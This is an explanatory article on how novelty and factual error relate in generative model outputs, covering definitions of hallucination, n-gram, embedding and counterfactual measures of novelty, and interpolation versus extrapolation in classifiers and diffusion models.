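# Novelty and factual error in the outputs of generative models

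## What does it mean for an output to be new, and for it to be false?

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce text, images, sound or other data resembling the examples in their training data. The best known are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others generate images or propose crystal structures. Language models sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, and people usually call these hallucinations. A common belief is that a model is accurate when it repeats what it learned and unreliable when it produces something new. Whether this is right depends largely on what "new" and "false" mean. With some meanings, the belief is true by definition, so we learn nothing about models from it.

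### Learning a distribution and drawing from it

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that for each stretch of training text the model gives high probability to the token that came next. After the words "The capital of France is", a model might put most of its probability on "Paris" and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage:

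P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A language model amounts to a probability distribution over all possible passages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the first and largest stage of training as density estimation, which means approximating a distribution from a sample of it. Image generators work on pixels and use different steps, but they also learn a distribution from examples and sample from it.

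This procedure doesn't mark outputs as copied or new. The same random sampling produces both memorised sentences and sentences nobody has written before. High probability doesn't show that a sentence was copied, since a bland invented sentence can be more probable than a rare one from the training data. Telling copied sentences from new ones requires searching the training data.

Kalai and colleagues consider a model that returns a random training document. It never produces anything new, and if the documents contain no errors, neither do its outputs. But it fails at density estimation because it gives zero probability to every sentence missing from the training data, including nearly everything a user might want written. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, divide all possible statements into those the training data contain and those they don't, and define a model's innovation rate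 as the total probability it puts on the second group. A useful model has an innovation rate above zero, unlike the model that copies.

### New words, new claims, new tasks

An output has wording novelty if no training document contains the same sequence of words. This is easy to produce. "Paris, which is north of Lyon and south of Lille, is the capital of France" may well qualify. Researchers usually measure wording novelty by the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) missing from the training data. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) does this and scores quality separately, because an unseen string of words may be nonsense. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers made 8,618 annotations of human and AI text. Of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, about 91% were not judged creative.

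Claim novelty depends on meaning, so a claim is new only if the training data do not contain it in any wording. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) counts all paraphrases of a statement as one item and defines a discovery as a statement that is both true and absent from the training data. Claims that follow from the data but are never stated there are harder to classify. Suppose the data state that Ana is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father, but never that Ana is Carla's grandmother. The grandmother claim is new under the strict definition, but Uzunoglu and colleagues would group it with the observed statements because the data already imply it. Either choice is reasonable, but if a study doesn't state its choice, readers can't tell whether its count of new claims includes many easy, true inferences.

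Task novelty is a property of the request. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes a clean case, in which a model is trained on arithmetic problems that never include zero and then tested on problems that do. Ordinary text contains some mathematical knowledge, so the experiment also includes models with no language pretraining.

Wording, tasks and claims can each be new without the others being new. A request to name the French capital in a made-up cipher is an unusual task, but the claim in the answer is old. A short biography of one's neighbour is an ordinary thing to ask for, yet almost any informative answer will make a new claim. Since only claims can be true or false, the belief that new outputs are more often false is fundamentally about new claims. Unusual wording and tasks are relevant because false claims might be more frequent when they are present.

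### False, unfaithful and fictional

A factual error is a false statement, whether or not it appears in the training data. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, applies a strict version of this standard. A claim must be literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even if astrologers believe it. An answer such as "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing.

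An output is unfaithful when it disagrees with a source that the model was supposed to follow. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. When a model accurately summarises an article that is wrong, its output is faithful but false. Many benchmarks score only faithfulness on such tasks. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts any fact in a summary that does not follow from the source text as a hallucination, even if it is true.

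The word "hallucination" has come to cover both novelty and factual error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers then applied it to summaries with unsupported content, and later to false statements in general. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, but a question-answering researcher might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every test should specify the "reference world" used to judge claims, which seems a minimal requirement.

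Some papers define hallucination, or a kind of it, as output without grounding in the training data. *The Map of Misbelief* defines "extrinsic" hallucination in roughly this way, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar definition in a recent benchmark. This definition can't be used to test whether new outputs are more often false, because it counts a true discovery as a hallucination and makes "new outputs are more often hallucinations" a tautology. The word "fact" needs similar care in the mathematical literature. In the framework Kalai and Vempala (2023) introduced in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a fact is any statement that the source of the training data produces with positive probability, so a superstition common in the source would count as a fact. Das and Srivastava point out that this definition involves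 no semantic notion of truth.

Fiction is a separate case. If a user asks for a detective story, its sentences are untrue, but nobody is asserting them. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into types for automatic detection, excludes creative fiction from its category of fabricated facts, and Ravichander and colleagues leave creative tasks out of their benchmark. The exemption has limits, since a historical novel may invent a soldier at Waterloo, but readers might still object if it misdates the battle. Without the exclusion, though, it would be far too easy to confirm the belief that novelty and error are linked, because users ask for stories that are both new and untrue.

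### Four kinds of claim

Crossing novelty with truth gives four cells.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | Paris is the capital of France. | People use only 10% of their brains. |
| New | The correct sum of two long numbers that nobody has added before | A citation of a court case that never took place |

The brain myth is included as an example because training data come from people, and people believe it. Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues (2026), in *Educational neuromyths in higher education*, analysed a survey of 269 university teachers in Ecuador, 72.8% of whom agreed that people use only a small part of the brain. It was a convenience sample, so the figure doesn't apply to teachers in general, but it shows that educated people can believe the myth. A model that repeats the myth may be accurately reproducing what its training data say.

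The long sum shows that a new claim can be true, and not just by rare accident. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a random pair has almost certainly never appeared in print. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 problems, consisting of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of 2- to 20-digit numbers. The training data surely contain the two-digit products but are unlikely to contain the long ones. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207, and all their mistakes were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Models from 2025 did much worse. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, drew 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and found that the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, among others, fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most of the errors came from misaligning the two numbers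 or mishandling a carry. A wrong answer to a new sum is both new and false, like the fake citation, so the novelty of the sum alone doesn't determine whether the answer is true.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which the judge found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. Even here, we can only infer that the nonexistent cases were new until someone searches the training data for them. Ravichander and colleagues found that nonexistent software packages that seemed to be a model's inventions often appeared in pretraining data under the same names.

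### The belief as an inequality

With claims as the unit, the belief under test is

P(false | new) > P(false | reproduced).

In words, a model's new claims are false more often than its reproduced ones. This can hold even if the model repeats some myths and gets some new sums right.

The overall error rate is a weighted sum of the two conditional rates, and the weight on the new claims is the innovation rate:

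P(false) = P(new) × P(false | new) + P(reproduced) × P(false | reproduced).

Two hypothetical models each make 1,000 claims, of which 200 are new and 800 are reproduced. In the first model, 30% of the new claims and 5% of the reproduced ones are false, which gives 60 + 40 = 100 false claims. In the second, 5% of the new claims and 11.25% of the reproduced ones are false, which gives 10 + 90 = 100. The belief that new claims are false more often than reproduced ones holds for the first model and fails for the second. The overall error rate can't reveal this difference, because it is 10% for both.

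It is also easy to confuse the share of false claims that are new with the share of new claims that are false. In the first case, 60% of the false claims are new, but only 30% of the new claims are false. A collection of notorious errors, most of them novel, is evidence about the 60%. The belief that new claims are more likely to be false depends instead on comparing the 30% with the 5% of other claims that are false.

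### Why a correlation is not enough

If somebody sorts a model's claims properly by hand and finds that the inequality holds, this does not show that models make errors because they depart from their training data. The training data are not a random selection of possible claims, because people mostly write down what they think is true, and they are often right. Claims copied from the data are therefore often true as well, and any false claim that nobody wrote is new by definition.

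Imagine a town of 100 people and a training set that lists every birthday correctly. Ignoring leap years, there are 36,500 possible claims of the form "this person's birthday is on that day". The 100 true ones are all in the data, and the other 36,400 are false. A model's birthday claim will therefore be right if it reproduces one from the data and wrong if it is new, however the model works inside. Kalai and colleagues state more generally that a factual error cannot be grounded in factually correct training data. With a perfect training set, P(false | reproduced) is zero, so a single error of any origin is enough to satisfy the inequality. Real training data contain many falsehoods, which weakens the effect, but it persists as long as most of what people write is true.

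This selection effect also applies to errors that have little to do with novelty in the ordinary sense. If the data give someone's birthday as 5 May and the model answers 4 May, it has failed to recall an old fact, but its answer counts as new and false because that claim is absent from the data. Ravichander and colleagues found something similar when models named the wrong colleges for US senators, although the correct information was often in the pretraining data. Here the error made the claim new, which is the reverse of what the belief supposes.

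Sorting outputs by question rather than by answer avoids part of this problem. *Assign and Add* (2026) trains small models on addition, with 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, and varies the fraction of pairs in the training set. The experimenters left sums out by choice, not because nobody believed them, so the missing sums are as true as the included ones. A gap in accuracy between the two groups would therefore be much better evidence that absence from training lowers accuracy. The models needed about a quarter of all pairs before they could add pairs they had never seen, and the main model exceeded 98% accuracy on its test problems.

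## How is the novelty of generated text measured?

To compare the error rates of new and reproduced claims, researchers have to sort outputs into the two groups. Training corpora are too large for people to read, so researchers search them with software. Most published measurements concern the novelty of wording rather than of claims, because exact runs of words are the easiest thing to search for.

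### Counting unseen runs of words

N-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that are missing from the training data, depends heavily on n. Suppose the training data consist of two sentences, "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the largest city in Italy", and a model outputs "Rome is the capital of France". All five two-word sequences in the output ("Rome is", "is the", "the capital", "capital of" and "of France") occur in the training data, so novelty is 0% at n = 2. It is also 0% at n = 3. At n = 4, one of the three sequences is new ("Rome is the capital"), so novelty is 33%. It rises to 50% at n = 5 and 100% at n = 6, where the only sequence is the whole sentence.

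In real text, too, almost every individual word has appeared before, while almost every run of 20 words is new. A novelty score therefore means little without the length of the runs being checked (n) and a comparison, usually with human writing.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Scanning a whole corpus for each n-gram would take far too long, and counting every n-gram in advance is impractical because the tables would be too large. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) put the five-token table for a 1.4-trillion-token corpus at 28 terabytes, and table size grows almost exponentially with the length of the n-gram.

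Their search engine uses a suffix array instead. A suffix is the stretch of text from some position to the end. The suffixes of "aabaca" in alphabetical order are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca", and they start at positions 5, 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4, counting from zero. That list of positions is the suffix array. Sorting places all suffixes with the same beginning next to each other, so every occurrence of a search string falls in one block. The first four suffixes in the example mark the four occurrences of "a". A program finds the edges of the block by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. Even for the five trillion tokens that Liu and colleagues indexed, about 42 halvings would be enough. On the 1.4-trillion-token corpus, a count took under 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of the length of the run.

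Other indexes trade storage against speed. The suffix array takes 7 bytes per token, including the text. Rusty-DAWG, the tool built for *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024), takes 29 bytes per token, but its search time doesn't grow with the corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text and covers 46 terabytes, but searches can take several seconds.

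These tools can only search released data. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has fully public training data. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) search all 4.6 trillion tokens of it for the longest matches with an answer in about 4.5 seconds. They warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output, and isn't evidence that what the output claims is true.

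### Are models or people more novel?

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) made the first broad comparison of novelty in model and human text, using a set of analyses called RAVEN. They tested three small models trained on Wikipedia articles, along with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In the Wikipedia models' output, 2% to 3% of two-word runs were new, meaning absent from the training data, compared with 6% in human text. For three-word runs, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for human text. For runs longer than about six words, the models' text was more novel than human text. However, GPT-2 occasionally copied passages of over 1,000 words.

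Merrill and colleagues found nearly the opposite with Pythia, a family of models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. New two-token runs made up 8% of the output of the largest model and 5% of human text. At ten tokens the model was less novel than people, at 93% against 98%. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | McCoy and colleagues | Merrill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 103 million words (Wikipedia models) or 7.7 billion (GPT-2) | 334 billion tokens |
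| Prompt | Over 500 words or tokens of a test document | None |
| Sampling | Only from the 40 likeliest next tokens | From all tokens |
| Human text | The real continuations of the prompts | Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff |
| Short runs | Models less novel | Model slightly more novel |
| Long runs | Models more novel | Model less novel |

The sampling method probably explains much of the disagreement about short runs. When Merrill and colleagues restricted Pythia to more likely tokens, its text became less novel than the newer human text, as in the older experiment.

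The choice of human text matters more for long runs. Merrill and colleagues also tried the Pile's own held-out documents as a baseline, but a quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and about 2.4% appeared there in full. Pythia looked more novel than people at every length against this baseline because so much of the "new" human text was duplicated. McCoy and colleagues also used held-out text, and their Wikipedia corpus was repetitive. It had 159 articles about different years of the same boat race, and one 100-word passage occurred 56 times. Duplicates may therefore have made their human writers look less original than they were, although this is inferred rather than measured.

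Model size may also contribute. In the Pythia family, the longest stretch of output that ended at a given token and also appeared in the training data averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model and 6.2 for the largest. The units differ too, and ten tokens usually make up fewer than ten words.

Both experiments are now dated, and neither included models with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included an OLMo model with that training. The paper's main score combines originality with quality, but it also reports the share of five-word runs that were new. In lines of poetry, that share was 71% for this model, 41% for the version without the extra training and 36% for the human reference lines. In solutions to practical problems with household objects, the figures were 56%, 52% and 60% respectively. Whether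 models or people produce more novel text therefore depends on the task and on the model's training.

Measured novelty also depends on which corpus the researchers search. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that training on human preferences lowered originality by about 30% on their index, which combines the novelty of word sequences of many lengths. Padmakumar and colleagues found that originality rose after such training. They suggest that the results differ because Lu and colleagues searched a general web corpus rather than each model's own training data.

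Researchers who study commercial models must search a substitute for the training data. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared the outputs of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other models of that time with 10 terabytes of web text. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's output lay in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. For people doing comparable tasks, the median was zero, although some film reviewers had plagiarised so heavily that the human average for reviews exceeded 7%. The models' wording was least novel in explanatory writing, where readers most expect facts and factual errors matter most. Their explanatory writing overlapped with the web at least three times as much as their creative writing did.

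### How word matching goes wrong

N-gram novelty can rank a sentence that repeats an old claim above one that makes a new claim. Suppose a model trained on the same two sentences as before outputs "France has Paris as its capital". The claim is old, but the sentence scores 100% because all five of its two-word runs are new. "Rome is the capital of France", which makes a new and false claim, scored 0% when also measured on two-word runs.

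A programmer can likewise rename every variable in a program without changing what it does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that each new name breaks up the matching text. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top.

These mistakes can reverse the answer to the main question. In the earlier hypothetical example, 60 of the model's 200 new claims were false (30%), as were 40 of its 800 reproduced claims (5%). A word-matching tool might label 300 reworded old claims as new, 15 of them false, and label 30 false new claims as reproduced because they consist of common phrases. The "new" group would then have 470 claims with 45 errors (9.6%), and the "reproduced" group would have 530 claims with 55 errors (10.4%). New claims would appear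 slightly more accurate than reproduced ones, even though the model's outputs were the same.

Word matching can also miss copying, so an n-gram's absence from the training data is weak evidence that a model produced it independently. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted those exact sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that the model could continue without having seen the sequence. Stricter filters that also removed partial matches cut the figure to about 1%.

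High n-gram novelty can also be a sign of bad writing. *Death of the Novel(ty)* found that expressions from OLMo models were less likely to make sense in context as their n-gram novelty increased, but found no such relation in human writing.

### Getting closer to meaning

One remedy is to count paraphrases as matches, which Lu and colleagues did by measuring how far apart the words of two passages are in meaning. For runs of at least 11 words, the gap in uniqueness between human novelists and an OLMo model was 3.7 percentage points with exact matching and 16.3 with paraphrases included. Much of the model's apparently new wording was close to text already on the web.

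A cruder remedy ignores wording and counts how many training passages mention the same people, places or things together. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses statistics of the pretraining corpus to estimate when a model is uncertain and should look something up. In the toy corpus, the count correctly treats "France has Paris as its capital" as familiar and flags the Rome sentence, because no training sentence mentions both Rome and France. But in a real corpus thousands of pages mention both, and the count can't show whether any of them state that Rome is the capital.

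Embeddings use more of the sentence. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the nearest passage d in the training corpus C:

novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

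Here φ gives the embedding, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, equal to 1 when they point the same way. An output that restates a training passage should score near zero, whatever its wording. In practice, Davydov and colleagues retrieve the 100 closest passages, compare them with the output in more detail, and divide the similarity by the typical similarity for human text. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as human writing typically is, and higher values mean less novelty.

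They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. Larger SmolLM2 models produced less novel text than smaller ones, consistent with the Pythia result. Training models to follow instructions made their text more novel, consistent with Padmakumar and colleagues. One example question was what happens if you swallow gum. The base model's answer, that it is not harmful, had a similarity of 4.88, while the instruction-trained model's answer, that it could cause a blockage, had a similarity of 0.51. The evaluation counted both answers as correct, although the reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system.

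Davydov and colleagues note that nonsense would also score as novel, so on question-answering tasks they keep only correct answers. That makes sense for studying generalisation, but it removes the errors needed to test whether novelty is linked to falsehood. Embeddings also make such a test harder, because a sentence with one wrong name or date is still about the same subject as the true one and will often have a similar embedding. For example, "Rome is the capital of France" may well get a low novelty score here too.

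### Training with and without the example

All these measures compare texts. Counterfactual memorisation asks whether seeing a particular training example changed what the model can do. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the model's accuracy on x, here the share of tokens it predicts correctly from the preceding ones. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. The score is the average accuracy of models trained on x minus the average accuracy of models that weren't.

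Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. A document's score is how much having seen it raised the models' accuracy on it. A press release in capital letters about job discrimination scored 0.65, or 65 percentage points, and a news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. An automatically generated notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the models learned its template from the many near-copies in the data.

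The low score for the notice shows how this measure can mislead. If thousands of documents contain the fact that Paris is the capital of France, removing one changes almost nothing, so a very familiar fact can score near zero. A low score means that the model didn't depend on that example, not that the content is new.

Another obstacle is that nobody can afford to retrain a large commercial model hundreds of times. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a measure that needs only the trained model. They divide the probability of a continuation after its original opening by its average probability after random openings. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it may also be likely after other openings because it is a common placeholder name. In the largest Llama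 and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test labels as memorised were merely common. On 50 passages where they also computed a counterfactual score, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so the new measure is only a rough substitute.

Different definitions of memorisation can give different results for the same training run. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, followed three strings of different frequency in an artificial language. Under a definition that counts a string as memorised once the model can predict it well, the most frequent string was memorised first. The order reversed under a counterfactual definition, because the model could learn much of the frequent string from patterns it shared with others.

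### Choosing a measure

An n-gram search of the model's own training data works well for measuring how novel the wording is, provided that the human baseline is free of duplicates and the sampling method is one people use in practice. Counterfactual memorisation suits the narrower question of whether a model depended on a particular document.

None of these scores can establish claim novelty on its own. Embeddings and shared names can narrow trillions of tokens to a few hundred candidate passages, but a person or a capable model then has to read them and judge whether any states the claim. If none does, the claim is probably new, though the search may have missed a passage. Task novelty depends on the request, so it can't be measured from the output alone. The most reliable approach is to choose in advance what to leave out of the training data, as *Assign and Add* did with some sums.

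## Does the difference between interpolation and extrapolation explain the errors?

One explanation for a link between novelty and error is that a model is reliable when it interpolates between its training examples but not when it extrapolates beyond them. If so, we could predict errors from where an output lies relative to the training data.

Curve fitting shows where this intuition comes from. Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the training data give its value at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A simple model joins neighbouring points with straight lines and extends the last line to the right. Between 0 and 3, its error never exceeds 0.25. At x = 4 it predicts 14 instead of 16, and at x = 6 it predicts 24 instead of 36.

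With several variables, "between" needs a definition. The usual one relies on the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A point belongs to the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Interpolation means predicting or producing a point in the hull, and extrapolation means doing so outside it. In the curve example, the hull of the x values is the range from 0 to 3. (Some researchers also say that a model "interpolates" when it fits every training example perfectly, which is a different idea.)

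### Nearly every new point is outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. Each number that describes an example is a dimension, so a small grey image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 dimensions.

A ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions shows why. Nearly all its volume is close to the surface, so a random new point typically lies about 0.99 from the centre. Along the line from the centre through the new point, a training point typically reaches only about 0.1, because most of its distance from the centre is in other directions. An average of training points can't reach further along the line than the furthest of them, so if none reaches 0.99, the new point is outside the hull.

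Balestriero and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. They state that as d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the N points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points.

However, the theorem they cite concerns whether all N points are corners of their own hull, not whether a new point lands inside it. A single point inside the hull of the others breaks that condition, even when a new point's chance of landing inside is still tiny. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) gives the relevant thresholds. In a ball, the hull covers almost none of the volume until N reaches roughly d^(d/2), which is 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. In a cube, the threshold is roughly 2.14^d, or about 10³³. These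 are limits for large d, so the figures for 100 dimensions are rough. Still, the correction strengthens the argument of Balestriero and colleagues, because somebody might collect 11 trillion examples but nobody will collect 10³³.

Real images don't fill a ball or a cube evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections. In one test, they used a trained network to represent each image as 512 numbers and checked the hull on a random selection of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. An image outside the hull on 30 numbers is also outside it on all 512, so adding the rest could not raise the share.

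Image classifiers nevertheless label many new images correctly. Their success can't be interpolation in this sense, because the new images aren't in the hull. The hull can't explain their mistakes either, since nearly all the images are outside it, whether the classifiers label them correctly or not.

### Drawing the hull in another space

One objection is that the hull should not be drawn in pixel space. At 1:30, the tip of a clock's hour hand is off the straight line between its positions at 12:00 and 3:00, so on the clock face it is outside their hull. But if we describe the hand by the time alone, 1:30 is between 12:00 and 3:00. Similarly, the thousands of pixels in an image may depend on a few underlying variables.

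*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) tested this idea on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The last hidden layer of each network had 128 units. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress their activity into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct it, then checked whether the classifier still worked on the reconstruction. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. In these small spaces, almost all the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

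The same network interpolates or extrapolates depending on how many numbers the researcher keeps. With 16 numbers, only about half of Bonnasse-Gahot's test images were in the hull. Yousefzadeh's *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull in a learned space of 64 dimensions. Compression can also create false interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular compression methods to the corners of high-dimensional cubes. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but many do in the flattened pictures. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that his compression kept what the classifier needs, which is a good reason to prefer his space to an arbitrary one, but it doesn't show that the compression preserved the hull.

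His most useful result doesn't depend on settling this. In the 16-dimensional space, where some test images fell inside the hull and others outside, he tested whether being in the hull or being close to a training image better predicted a correct label. Closeness was a much better predictor. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was at risk of being mislabeled, while one just outside the hull but near a training image usually got the right label. Hull membership had no reliable effect across his networks and datasets. For the weakest networks, though, some measures of closeness also failed to predict correct labels on photographs.

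This partly supports the original intuition, since unfamiliar inputs were harder for these classifiers. But the inputs were unfamiliar because they were far from the training data, and that distance can be measured without a convex hull. Researchers who generate crystals, for instance, can measure how far a new structure is from known ones. The networks were also small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to models that generate text or images.

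### Errors between known examples

Interpolation can produce errors. In the curve example, the outputs between training examples were nearly correct only because x² changes smoothly. Suppose the true rule is instead 0 for every x below 1.5 and 1 for every x above it. A model that joins the points at x = 1 and x = 2 with a straight line will predict 0.5 halfway between them, a value the true rule never gives.

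Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, found errors of this kind in diffusion models, a common type of image generator. A mode is a region where the data are concentrated, and mode interpolation means producing samples in the empty space between two modes. They define a hallucination as a sample with zero or negligible probability under the true source of the data. This is narrower than factual error in one way, but broader in that it includes images that need not assert anything, such as one with a strange hand.

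Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to the examples in many small steps, until only noise is left, and teaching a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The network's predictions amount to an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log of the probability density p:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

The score points towards places where the data are denser, so following it moves a noisy sample towards something that looks like data.

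Aithal and colleagues showed how this goes wrong in a one-dimensional experiment. They drew 50,000 training numbers from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Near the end of generation, when hardly any noise remains, the true score for a sample x between the first two centres is approximately (m − x)/0.05², where m is the nearer centre. The score changes from about −190 at x = 1.49, a strong push down towards 1, to about +190 at x = 1.51, a strong push up towards 2.

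To copy the true score near 1.5, the network's output would have to swing from one extreme to the other within a tiny interval. Networks tend to learn smoother functions, so the learned score changes gradually and is too weak across a band around 1.5. A sample that enters the band is pushed only weakly, and generation may end before it reaches either centre. The result might be 1.6, which the true source almost never produces.

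Aithal and colleagues generated 100 million numbers and found some between the modes, where there were no training examples. Fewer appeared there when the model had more training data or took more steps to remove the noise. When the researchers moved the third mode's centre from 3 to 4, fewer samples landed in the widened gap. In a two-dimensional version with 25 modes in a square grid, the model interpolated only between nearest neighbours. The interpolated samples disappeared when the researchers used the true score instead of the network's estimate, which is the best evidence that the errors came from the learned score and not from the procedure for removing noise.

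Their image experiments are suggestive but harder to interpret. One training set contained small pictures divided into three columns, one for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon. Each shape appeared half the time. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated pictures did. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, produced hands with missing or extra fingers, sometimes as many as eight.

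These errors may not be interpolations. Each training picture has no squares or one, so a picture with two is outside the range if we count squares, as is a hand with eight fingers if we count fingers. Aithal and colleagues place the interpolation in the network's internal representation, where pictures with two squares appeared between pictures with a square near the top and pictures with one near the bottom. But they saw this on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, one of the eight methods that put the corners of a cube inside their own hull. They offer mode interpolation as a hypothesis for the errors in hands.

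Later work supports the role of smoothness. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) links hallucinations to the smoothness of the score and proposes adjusting it during generation. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to sharpen the score between modes. Aithal and colleagues found that in samples that ended up between modes, the model's running estimate of the final result kept changing late in generation. A filter based on this removed 95% of the hallucinated numbers in the one-dimensional test and kept 98% of the valid ones. On hands, it removed 80% and kept 81%.

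### When the gap ought to be filled

Sharper scores are not always an improvement, because some gaps in training data contain good examples. Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, trained a diffusion model on 60,000 faces that were either clearly smiling or clearly not. They steered generation with a classifier that pulled each face towards both categories at once. The model produced faces with faint smiles, which they had tried to remove from its training data. Experiments with age and hair colour gave similar results.

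A few faint smiles may have passed the filter, so a synthetic version of the experiment is a cleaner test. Each training image showed a white circle on a black background, with its centre in the left or right fifth of the picture. With the same steering, 78% of generated images on average had a circle in the middle three-fifths, where no training image had one. About 4% had no circle or two circles. The share in the middle could rise above 90% when the classifier's output changed gradually across the gap.

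Without steering, the model rarely produced a faint smile. It also isn't always clear what a correct intermediate would be. Halfway between black and blond hair might be brown hair, or hair that is black on one side and blond on the other. Deschenaux and colleagues also had trouble with some attributes, including the rotation of three-dimensional objects.

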